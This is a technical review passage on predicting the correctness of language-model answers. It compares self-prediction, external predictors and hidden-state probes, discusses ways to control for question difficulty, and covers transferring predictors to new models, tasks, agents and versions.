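Qwen is the better predictor in every comparison, which could hide an advantage from self-prediction. Averaging over both models removes this effect. Write $A_{p \to t}$ for the AUROC of predictor $p$ on target model $t$. The average advantage of self-prediction is then

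$$D = \tfrac12\bigl[(A_{L \to L} + A_{Q \to Q}) - (A_{Q \to L} + A_{L \to Q})\bigr].$$

With only the question as input, $D$ is 0.013. For two pairs of smaller models, the same formula gives 0.005 (Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B) and 0.009 (Qwen2.5-7B with Llama3.1-8B). On about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so these results are compatible with no advantage. But all three are positive, so a very small advantage is still possible.

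When the predictor also sees the response, $D$ is negative, at −0.017 for the large pair and −0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B with Llama3.1-8B. The predictor's knowledge matters more here. Gemma3-4B predicted the correctness of its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while Gemma3-27B, trained on the same answers, reached 83.1%.

Xiao and colleagues also had five models judge their own and one another's answers without any training, to check that fine-tuning hadn't erased their self-knowledge. The average AUROC was 0.685 when a model judged itself and 0.694 when it judged another. Qwen3-8B was the best judge for each of the five target models, but it did worse on its own answers (0.794) than on the other models' answers (0.819 to 0.844). This makes sense, because a model that has learned something false will both give the wrong answer and judge it to be correct.

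*Would this change your answer?* applied the same test to behavior instead of correctness. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how a model's responses would change if the prompt changed, and each predicted the other's behavior as accurately as the other predicted its own. This conflicts with earlier work. According to *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models predicted their own behavior better than outside observers did.

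### Do models know their own strengths?

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026) covers 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before trying each problem, each model answered yes or no to whether it could solve it. The paper then tests, for every pair of models, whether the model that was more confident on a problem was also more successful on it.

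Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, averaged only 0.037 on general-knowledge questions from SQuAD and 0.025 on competition problems from OmniMath. Even this small effect vanished between models of similar overall accuracy.

The one exception was the MATH benchmark, where the average was 0.072 and the effect remained between equally accurate models. Almost all of the effect came from pairs in which only one model was trained in step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning-trained models often solved the problem first and then reported whether they had succeeded, which gives a useful score but takes about as much work as answering.

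The paper also compares three ways of predicting whether a particular model will succeed. Own confidence is, as before, the share of "yes" replies over 20 self-assessments. Consensus is the average of one reply from each model. The text classifier uses simple features of the question and of the reasoning behind the self-assessment, such as length and the number of words like "maybe" and "wait". The figures are AUROC.

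| Benchmark and target model | Own confidence | Consensus | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

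Consensus beat the model's own confidence in six of the seven rows. Polling many models predicted whether GPT-4o would solve a math problem better than asking GPT-4o 20 times did. One would expect this if the models' replies mostly reflect a shared estimate of question difficulty.

The text classifier's results suggest that the models' reasoning often contained signs of trouble that were missing from their yes/no replies. However, all of this concerns only stated confidence, and a model's hidden states could still contain useful information about its chances of success that its replies don't reflect.

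### Reading the hidden states

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the hidden states directly by training two question-only predictors for each of their six target models, using the same graded TriviaQA answers. One was a logistic regression on an OpenAI embedding of the question. The other was a probe on the target model's hidden state after the model had read the question.

The probe is very simple. If $\mu_{\text{true}}$ is the average hidden state before right answers and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ the average before wrong ones, it takes the direction

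$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

and scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along $w$. The table averages the AUROC over the six target models.

| Test questions | OpenAI embedding | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
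| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA, which both predictors had trained on, the classifier using an outside embedding did better than the probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six. On new kinds of factual question, the probe was clearly better. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the embedding classifier had learned quirks of the trivia questions, while the probe had found a more general sign of whether the model would answer correctly. The probe's scores for questions to which a model replied "I don't know" support this, as they were among the lowest, below those for questions the model answered incorrectly.

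Both methods performed close to chance on GSM8K, and more trivia questions didn't help the probe. The probe did well on simple arithmetic, so numbers alone don't explain the poor results. A word problem takes several steps, and whether the model will make a mistake in one of them may not be determined when it has only read the question.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the hidden states do contain information about success in mathematics, even though a probe trained on trivia doesn't detect it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several mathematics benchmarks and on programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's AUROC on mathematics was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a classifier that used only the words in the question.

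Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states reflect a problem's difficulty for humans or for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, where student results show how hard each problem is for humans. Probes predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64, but still better than human difficulty predicted it.

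The linear probe performed worse when the target model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three levels of reasoning effort. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised its accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, which means that much of the information was still there in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect.

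Lugoloobi and colleagues describe the difficulty in the hidden states as "model-specific". Their experiment shows that it differs from difficulty for human students, but doesn't show that it also differs from difficulty for other language models. A builder would need to know whether it does before deciding that an outside predictor is missing something.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Xiao and colleagues find that an outside model predicts success about as well as the target model does, while the probe studies find useful information inside the target model. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies' outside predictors vary widely in strength.

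| Study | Outside predictor | Predictor with access to the target model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Fine-tuned model of about 70 billion parameters | The target model itself, fine-tuned | About equal on MMLU from the question alone |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters | Nonlinear probe | About equal overall |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Logistic regression on an embedding | Linear probe | Outside better on familiar trivia, inside better on new factual questions |
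| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Classifier based on word frequencies | Linear probe | Inside better on mathematics |

Li and colleagues' comparison is informative because both of their predictors, an outside reader and a probe, are fairly strong. They trained both on mathematics, for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, and tested them on mathematics, code and factual questions. Across the nine combinations of model size and test subject, the average AUROC was 0.672 for the outside reader and 0.667 for the probe. But the outside reader was also a Qwen2.5 model, so it may have shared many of the target models' gaps in knowledge.

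Hidden states therefore appear most valuable when compared with a weak external predictor. But even if a strong external predictor performs as well as one that uses hidden states, the hidden states may still contain additional information.

Agreement between models can hide private information. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 85% of questions. A predictor that knew only the second model's results would be right about the first model 85% of the time. Perfect private information could improve predictions on only the remaining 15%, so even a real advantage would look small on the full test set. It would be clearer on the questions where the two models' results differ.

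A predictor may also fail to use information it has. The two probes on GPT-OSS-20B read the same hidden states, yet one reached an AUROC of 0.64 and the other 0.76. Likewise, fine-tuning Llama3-70B on its own record may not have taught it to use everything in its hidden states.

Two predictors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes, so the direct test is to combine them. A builder with access to the hidden states can fit one logistic regression on the outside predictor's score alone and another on that score plus the probe's, then compare the two on new questions. If the second isn't better, the probe adds nothing useful to the outside predictor's score.

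If it is better, the extra information still may not be private. Another model's hidden states might reflect equally well how famous a city is, for example, and an OpenAI embedding might not. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) sets up the comparison needed to check this. It treats the hidden state $h$ as a combination of two parts,

$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}},$$

where any model that reads the question can work out $z_{\text{public}}$, and $z_{\text{private}}$ depends on the particular model, for instance on whether it managed to recall a fact. The test compares a probe on the target model's hidden states with one on another model's hidden states, both trained to predict the same grades. Only an advantage over the second probe would point to private information.

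### Holding difficulty constant

A predictor trained on correctness will usually correlate with the target model's internal confidence, because both tend to be low on hard questions. A partial correlation estimates how much of the relationship remains among equally difficult questions. With $p$ for the predictor's score, $c$ for internal confidence and $d$ for difficulty, scaled so that higher values mean easier questions, it is

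$$r_{pc \cdot d} = \frac{r_{pc} - r_{pd}\,r_{cd}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pd}^2)(1 - r_{cd}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that the predictor's correlation with internal confidence is 0.60, its correlation with difficulty is 0.70, and the correlation between internal confidence and difficulty is 0.75. (These figures are invented.) Then

$$r_{pc \cdot d} = \frac{0.60 - 0.70 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.49)(1 - 0.5625)}} = \frac{0.075}{0.472} \approx 0.16.$$

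Difficulty alone would produce 0.525 of the 0.60 correlation between the predictor's score and the target model's internal confidence, so the correlation is weak evidence that the predictor tracks how sure the model is. Among questions of equal difficulty, the score would account for less than 3% of the variation in internal confidence.

One way to measure a question's difficulty is the share of models, excluding the target model, that answer it correctly. Including the target model would make its own result part of the control. With only a few models, the measure will be noisy, and noise makes the partial correlation too high because the formula removes only the difficulty that the measure captures. In the example, if 12.5% of the variation in measured difficulty were noise, the correct partial correlation would be zero. A builder should therefore use as many models as possible and treat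 a small positive result with suspicion.

Another method is to leave out extreme questions. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* compares the 20 models' collective confidence on each question with their collective performance. On SQuAD, the correlation was 0.59, but it fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models succeeded, nearly all failed, or nearly all gave the same reply about their confidence. On OmniMath, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. So the models' collective confidence matches their performance mainly on very easy and very hard questions.

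Part of that drop is a statistical artifact, because cutting off both ends of a range always weakens a correlation. On SQuAD, this effect could explain the whole drop if the cut reduced the spread of the confidence scores to about a third of its original size. That is a large reduction, but the paper doesn't rule it out.

The strictest control is to compare different answers to the same question. If the target model answers a question ten times and gets it right six times, the question's difficulty is the same for all ten answers. A predictor that ranks the six right answers above the four wrong ones must be using the answers themselves. Many questions can't be used for this test because they don't produce both right and wrong answers; only 15% did in Cacioli's data from Gemma 3 4B.

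### Confidently wrong answers

A predictor may be tracking the target model's internal confidence, tracking the question's difficulty, or answering the question itself. These explanations predict different scores only in less common cases. When a question is easy, for example, the target model is usually confident and correct, so the predictor should give a high score under all three explanations.

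| Case | Score if it follows internal confidence | Score if it follows difficulty | Score if the predictor knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, target model sure and right | High | High | High |
| Hard question, target model unsure and wrong | Low | Low | Low |
| Easy question, target model sure and wrong | High | High | Low |
| Hard question, target model sure and wrong | High | Low | Low |
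| Hard question, target model unsure but right | Low | Low | High |

Confidently wrong answers are the most informative because they distinguish internal confidence from correctness and, when the question is hard, from difficulty. In an example from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Mistral 7B gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The probe's score for that question was among the highest for any wrong answer in the dataset. The score was badly wrong as a prediction of correctness, but it may have accurately measured how sure Mistral was.

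A builder can run this test by sampling ten answers to each question from the target model and counting the model as confident on a question if all ten agree.

- Take only the answers on which the target model was sure, and compute how well the predictor separates right from wrong. A predictor that follows internal confidence alone should have an AUROC near 0.5. A higher value means that it is also using difficulty or its own knowledge.
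- Take only the wrong answers, and compute how well the predictor's score separates those on which the target model was sure from those on which it was not. A predictor that simply knows the right answers should be near 0.5, because it gives all of these a low score. A higher value suggests that it is following internal confidence, provided that the two groups of questions are about equally hard.

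Both comparisons need enough confident mistakes. With 50 of them and 500 other answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so only a value above about 0.58 would be convincing. If the target model is right 98% of the time and is confident in half its wrong answers, finding 50 confident mistakes would take about 5,000 graded questions. Choosing harder questions would reduce that number. It would also make the failure rate unrealistically high, which matters for calibration but not for this test.

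## Moving the predictor to new tasks and new models

Whether a predictor will work on new tasks or new models depends on what it has learned. If it has learned which questions are hard for language models in general, its scores should still be useful for a new target model. If it checks answers against its own knowledge, its scores should still be useful on other subjects where that knowledge is good. If it has only learned the gaps in one model's knowledge, its scores may be useless elsewhere.

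An operator may need to move a predictor when a different model answers the same kind of question, when the same model gets a new kind of question, or when the provider releases a new version of the model. Each change can affect the order of the scores, which AUROC measures, without affecting their calibration, or the reverse.

### A new target model

Xiao and colleagues tested their predictor on two models whose answers it had never seen. These were Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with four times as many parameters as the predictor. The questions came from MMLU, as in training. The table compares the predictor with one trained on about 10,000 of the new model's graded answers, and with the new model's P(True).

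| Target model | Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Predictor trained on eight other models | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Phi-3-mini | Predictor trained on Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| Phi-3-mini | P(True) | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-32B | Predictor trained on eight other models | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-32B | Predictor trained on Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-32B | P(True) | 0.861 | 0.074 |

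As in the earlier tests, some of the multi-model predictor's advantage on Phi-3-mini may come from its longer training. But an operator who has just switched models has no graded answers from the new model, and the multi-model predictor didn't need any.

Pedapati and colleagues also found that classifiers built for one language model worked well on another model's answers. The classifiers use features that measure how much a model's answers change when the prompt changes, which may mean much the same thing for any model.

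Probes on hidden states are harder to move, because each model has its own internal coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by describing each hidden state relative to a shared set of anchor examples. A probe fitted to one model then works on another without retraining. On trivia tasks, its AUROC was at most 0.015 below that of a probe fitted to the new model. When the task was to predict from a partial solution whether a model would solve a MATH problem, the AUROC was 0.780, a loss of 0.038.

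### Shared difficulty and its limits

Predictors probably carry over to new models because many of the same questions are hard for different language models. Xiao and colleagues point out that in ten of MMLU's 57 subjects, the standard deviation of their models' accuracies was below five percentage points. This is weak evidence because it covers so few of the subjects. Better evidence is that training on eight models' records improved predictions for Llama3.1-8B even when the predictor was given only the question.

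Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) offer some indirect support in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained small and large language models on ten different collections of text and measured how well each model predicted the text of six test sets. Most of the collections that helped a model with 57 million parameters also helped one with 760 million, although training the smaller model took 1/175 as much compute. Models of different sizes seem to learn similar things from the same text, and commercial models probably share much of their training text.

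However, Khaddaj and colleagues didn't test whether models already in use fail on the same questions. The relationship was also weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA than on the other test sets, especially for the smallest models. Researchers often use factual question sets like these two to test confidence predictors.

Shared difficulty should be a poor guide when the target model has far more knowledge than the predictor. A predictor based on Qwen3-8B can catch a wrong answer if it has learned the right one. On questions beyond its knowledge, it has to rely on the wording and on how hard such questions usually are. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that training on several models may then help less. The strongest models of late 2026 are much further ahead of Qwen3-8B than Qwen3-32B is, so the AUROC of 0.877 probably wouldn't carry over to them.

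The other risk is a target model with unusual weaknesses. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate model on TruthfulQA, and every probe from another model performed near chance on it. Its own probe worked well, so its hidden states did contain useful information about its mistakes.

### New agents

The same problem is more expensive with agents, because a single run can take many steps. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) examined an external predictor that reads a coding agent's actions and the feedback the agent gets, then estimates whether the run will succeed. The system stops the run early to save money if the predicted probability of success or of failure reaches 0.95.

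The data covered 4,989 runs by ten agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each agent. Across all runs the system stopped as successes, the average score was only 0.019 above the actual success rate. For gpt-5-mini, the gap was 0.186. The system stopped 235 of gpt-5-mini's runs as successes, but only 78% of them had succeeded.

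Part of such a gap can come from a difference in overall success rates. Suppose the success rate was $\pi$ in training and is $\pi'$ for the new agent, but successful runs look the same as before and so do failed ones. The correct probability $p$ for a run with score $s$ is then given by

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = r\,\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If the success rate falls from 60% to 40%, $r$ is 0.44, and a score of 0.95 should be lowered to 0.89. Cao applied this correction using each agent's true success rate. The gap for gpt-5-mini fell only from 0.186 to 0.142, so about three quarters of it had some other cause.

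Cao then left out two agents at a time, so that the same predictor scored both. For most pairs, the corrected gaps were similar, with a median difference of 0.018 for predicted successes and 0.039 for predicted failures. Two large errors, which an average over agents would have hidden, persisted whichever other agent was left out. The median gap was 0.138 for gpt-5-mini's predicted successes and 0.111 for claude-opus-4.6's predicted failures.

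These errors may be specific to the benchmark. Cao couldn't confirm either of them on TerminalBench, a second test for agents. For gpt-5-mini, the predicted probability of success never reached 0.95, so there were no decisions to check. The SWE-bench test was also easier than real use in one respect, because all ten agents attempted the same 500 tasks. The predictor reads the task description, so it could probably recognize tasks on which other agents had failed.

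Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use a simpler predictor for agents, a logistic regression on 48 statistics of the token probabilities across a run. They trained it on several datasets and then tested it on GAIA, a test of planning and tool use that they had left out of the training data. It had the lowest ECE there of the methods they compared. The predictor works only if the API returns token probabilities.

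### A new task for the same model

Xiao and colleagues also tested their MMLU-trained predictor on TriviaQA. The target model was probably Llama3.1-8B, because the other figures in the table match their results for that model.

| Score on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on TriviaQA, one model's record | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Predictor trained on MMLU, eight models' records | 0.896 | 0.105 |
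| The same, after recalibration on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| P(True), no training | 0.839 | 0.155 |

The predictor ranked answers from the new dataset as well as a predictor trained on that dataset, but its scores were badly calibrated. Recalibrating on about 700 graded answers fixed most of the miscalibration. A predictor trained on eight models' TriviaQA answers is a fairer comparison for the AUROC. It reached 0.905 for Llama3.1-8B, so changing the dataset lowered the AUROC by about 0.01.

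Question-only predictors have done much worse. Nguyen's embedding classifier transferred poorly, and so did the probes of Zhu and colleagues, who recommend them only for questions like those in the training data.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, saw the same problem with a broader set of questions. They collected 22 reasoning datasets and held out whole types of reasoning, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. Their question-only predictors generally had a lower AUROC on the held-out types. In some cases, even a predictor trained on more than 20,000 of the target model's results did poorly. OpenAI's embeddings were the best features when the test questions resembled the training questions, but when they didn't, the embeddings often did worse than simple averages of word vectors. The richer embeddings may have made it easier to learn patterns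 that held only in the training datasets.

### Does reading the answer explain the difference?

Xiao and colleagues' predictor may have transferred better because its input includes the answer. A predictor given only the question learns which kinds of question the target model gets wrong, and a new dataset contains different kinds. With the answer as input, a predictor can also check whether the answer is true, using facts that are equally useful for exam and trivia questions, such as that Jefferson was the third president.

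No one has tested this directly. Xiao and colleagues didn't try their question-only predictor on a new dataset. Their method also differs from Zhu and colleagues' in other ways that could matter. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on eight models' records, while Zhu and colleagues fitted a small probe for each target model.

There is also evidence that a predictor can transfer to new tasks without reading the answer, and that reading the answer doesn't guarantee transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probes transferred well from trivia to other factual questions, although the probes had the advantage of reading the target model's hidden states.

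*Grounding Probes* (2026) tests predictors that do read the answer. A separate model processes the generated text, and a probe on its hidden states flags unsupported claims. The probes were fitted on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries based on supplied documents, and tested on HaluEval, which contains examples with and without false claims. The AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summarization. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the dialogue result. It does contain summaries, yet the AUROC on summarization still fell by 0.10 to 0.17.

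I think reading the answer probably helps when the predictor knows enough to judge it, as it often would in a trivia quiz. To test this fairly, one could train two predictors of the same size on the same graded answers, hiding the text of the answers from one, and then try both on a new dataset.

### Which datasets transfer to which

Results for probes on hidden states suggest that transfer also depends on the target model and on how similar the tasks are. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted probes on three datasets and tested each probe on the other two. For a Llama model, the probes were more accurate than a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome, by 18.9 percentage points on the datasets they were fitted on and 15.2 points on the others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes were on average less accurate than this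 baseline.

Transfer within mathematics seems easier. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains a probe that signals when a reasoning model should abandon a problem. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a probe trained on the school-level problems of GSM8K did nearly as well as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction worked slightly less well, but the probe still outperformed all the comparison methods.

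Training on a wider range of data can help a predictor transfer to new tasks. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the AUROC on two of those datasets by 0.23 to 0.42 for Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but by at most 0.05 for the much older GPT-2 models. Xiao and colleagues' predictor gained far less from training on both MMLU and TriviaQA, perhaps because it already transferred well.

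Moving from short benchmark questions to open-ended writing is a bigger change. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that probes trained on benchmarks remained competitive overall with other methods on open-ended text, but that their ranking varied across target models.

### A later version of the same model

Few studies have followed a predictor from one version of a model to the next. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Its method, CoCal, trains a small network to predict correctness while the target model is still learning. The network takes the target model's hidden states as input, so it isn't strictly an external predictor.

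The target model, Qwen3-8B, was learning mathematics by reinforcement learning. It attempted problems, a program graded the answers, and training made successful attempts more likely. In each of 120 steps it gave eight answers to each of 256 questions, for a total of 245,760 graded answers. Ni and colleagues saved the model after 40, 80 and 120 steps, then tested each saved version with networks trained on the answers up to a different step.

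In these six mismatched pairs, the AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.893 and the ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. The matching network for the final version had an AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.096, so a mismatch made little difference. But only three of the pairs test the network on a later version of the model than those it was trained on. In the other three, the network had already been trained on answers from the version it was scoring, because its training data included all the earlier steps.

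The versions were also fairly similar. Between steps 40 and 120, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39% to 47%, while on the easier MATH500 it fell from 87% to 86%. A new commercial release may differ much more from the model it replaces.

Ni and colleagues also applied CoCal to versions of Qwen3-8B that had learned mathematics by two other methods, both of which also teach the model to state its confidence. CoCal's scores were better than the stated confidence at all three stages with the first method, but clearly better only at step 40 with the second. The second method makes the model reason about its own uncertainty, which probably changes its hidden states more.

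Another test moved the network from mathematics to five sets of factual questions. The table shows results averaged over the datasets in each subject. CoCal's AUROC figures come from a version trained on right-or-wrong labels, and its ECE figures come from a version whose labels also reflected how often the model solved each problem.

| Score | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, factual | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual |
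|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCal | 0.896 | 0.726 | 0.103 | 0.104 |
| Same network, final version's answers only | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.120 | 0.176 |
| Self-consistency | 0.904 | 0.739 | 0.129 | 0.322 |
| Token probability | 0.843 | 0.717 | 0.172 | 0.559 |

CoCal's AUROC fell by 0.17 on the factual questions. Most of that fall probably happened because right and wrong answers were harder to tell apart there, rather than because CoCal transferred poorly. The AUROC of self-consistency, which needs no training and so has nothing to transfer, fell by almost as much.

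The ECE hardly changed, the reverse of what happened to Xiao and colleagues' predictor. This may be partly luck, because the network gave fairly low scores on all the factual datasets for which Ni and colleagues' results compare its average score with the model's accuracy, and low scores are better calibrated on datasets where the model does badly. On SQuAD, the average score of 0.35 was close to the model's accuracy of 32%, but on WebQuestions the average score was 0.44 and the accuracy was 57%.

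The second row of the table is the most useful for builders. Networks trained on the same number of answers, all from the final version of the model, transferred less well. Ni and colleagues suggest that the earlier versions' extra mistakes caused the difference. If the same is true of external predictors, it would be worth keeping old versions' graded answers and adding them to the training data for a new version's predictor.

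A large upgrade can still make an old predictor nearly useless. Suppose a predictor scores 900 ordinary questions at 0.9 and 100 hard ones at 0.1, and the old version of the model gets exactly 90% of the ordinary questions and 10% of the hard ones right. The new version gets 95% of the ordinary questions and 90% of the hard ones right.

| | Old version | New version | New version, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
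| Accuracy | 82% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Recalibration raises the two scores to 0.95 and 0.90, which removes the calibration error. But the predictor barely separates the target model's right answers from its wrong ones, because the questions it learned to score lower are no longer much harder than the rest for this model.

### Predicting a new model from 100 answers

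Grading thousands of answers for every new version of a model would be expensive. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to reduce this number to about 100 by using the results of older models.

1. Collect graded results from many older models on the same questions.
2. Choose 100 of these questions as a reference set. The results of model $m$ on them form a list of zeros and ones, $g(m)$, which serves as a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.
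3. Train one classifier on all the older models. For each question $q$, it reads the profile $g(m)$ along with features $f(q)$, such as the similarity between $q$ and each reference question, and it predicts whether $m$ will answer correctly.
4. When a new model comes out, test it on the 100 reference questions and give its profile to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

For the main test, they trained the classifier on eight OpenAI models, from text-ada-001 to GPT-3.5, used two more to choose the settings, and tested it on four new models, all versions of GPT-4. On familiar kinds of question, it did only slightly worse than predictors trained on each new model's results for about 21,000 questions. Using more than 100 reference questions helped little, and choosing them at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

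On new kinds of question, no method was consistently best, and predictions were mostly poor. Ignoring the new model's profile sometimes gave better predictions. The 100 answers can therefore replace a large record for a new model, but not for a new task.

This predictor sees only the question. The same idea could probably work with one that reads the answer, by putting a summary of the new model's 100 results in the prompt where Xiao and colleagues put the model's name. In their tests, including the name improved AUROC little, so the summary would have to be more informative than the name to be worth adding.

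### A transfer test

Anyone who plans to move a predictor to a new task or model should test it under the same kind of change. The test requires graded answers from several target models on several datasets, preferably with the same questions for every model.

1. For a new target model, leave out one model's answers entirely. Train on the others and test on the missing model, using questions that weren't in the training data. Repeat this for each model. To prepare for an upgrade, train on the older versions and test on the newest.
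2. For a new task, leave out a whole dataset. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) has a thorough design that keeps the target model fixed and tests all twelve ordered pairs of four benchmarks. Transfer can work in one direction and fail in the other.
3. If both will change at once, leave out a model and a dataset together. Success on each change separately doesn't guarantee success on both.
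4. Choose the training settings on yet another dataset. Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that their predictors overfitted because the data for choosing settings resembled the training data.
5. Compute AUROC and ECE separately for every combination of model and dataset, and look at the worst results as well as the average. Compare them with a score that needs no training and, if possible, with a predictor trained on the new data.
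6. Set aside a few hundred graded answers from the new model or dataset, recalibrate on those, and measure both again on the rest.

Pooling answers from different datasets before computing AUROC can be misleading. For example, if two datasets are the same size, a target model might get 90% of the first right and 30% of the second, while a predictor gives every answer in the first a score of 0.9 and every answer in the second 0.3. Within each dataset the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For the pooled answers it is 0.81, because the dataset with the higher score also has more correct answers.

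If the predictor's AUROC has fallen close to the untrained score's, the untrained score is the better choice until there are enough graded answers to retrain the predictor. A few hundred answers may be too few to show a small drop in AUROC, so the operator should keep grading a random sample after the move.
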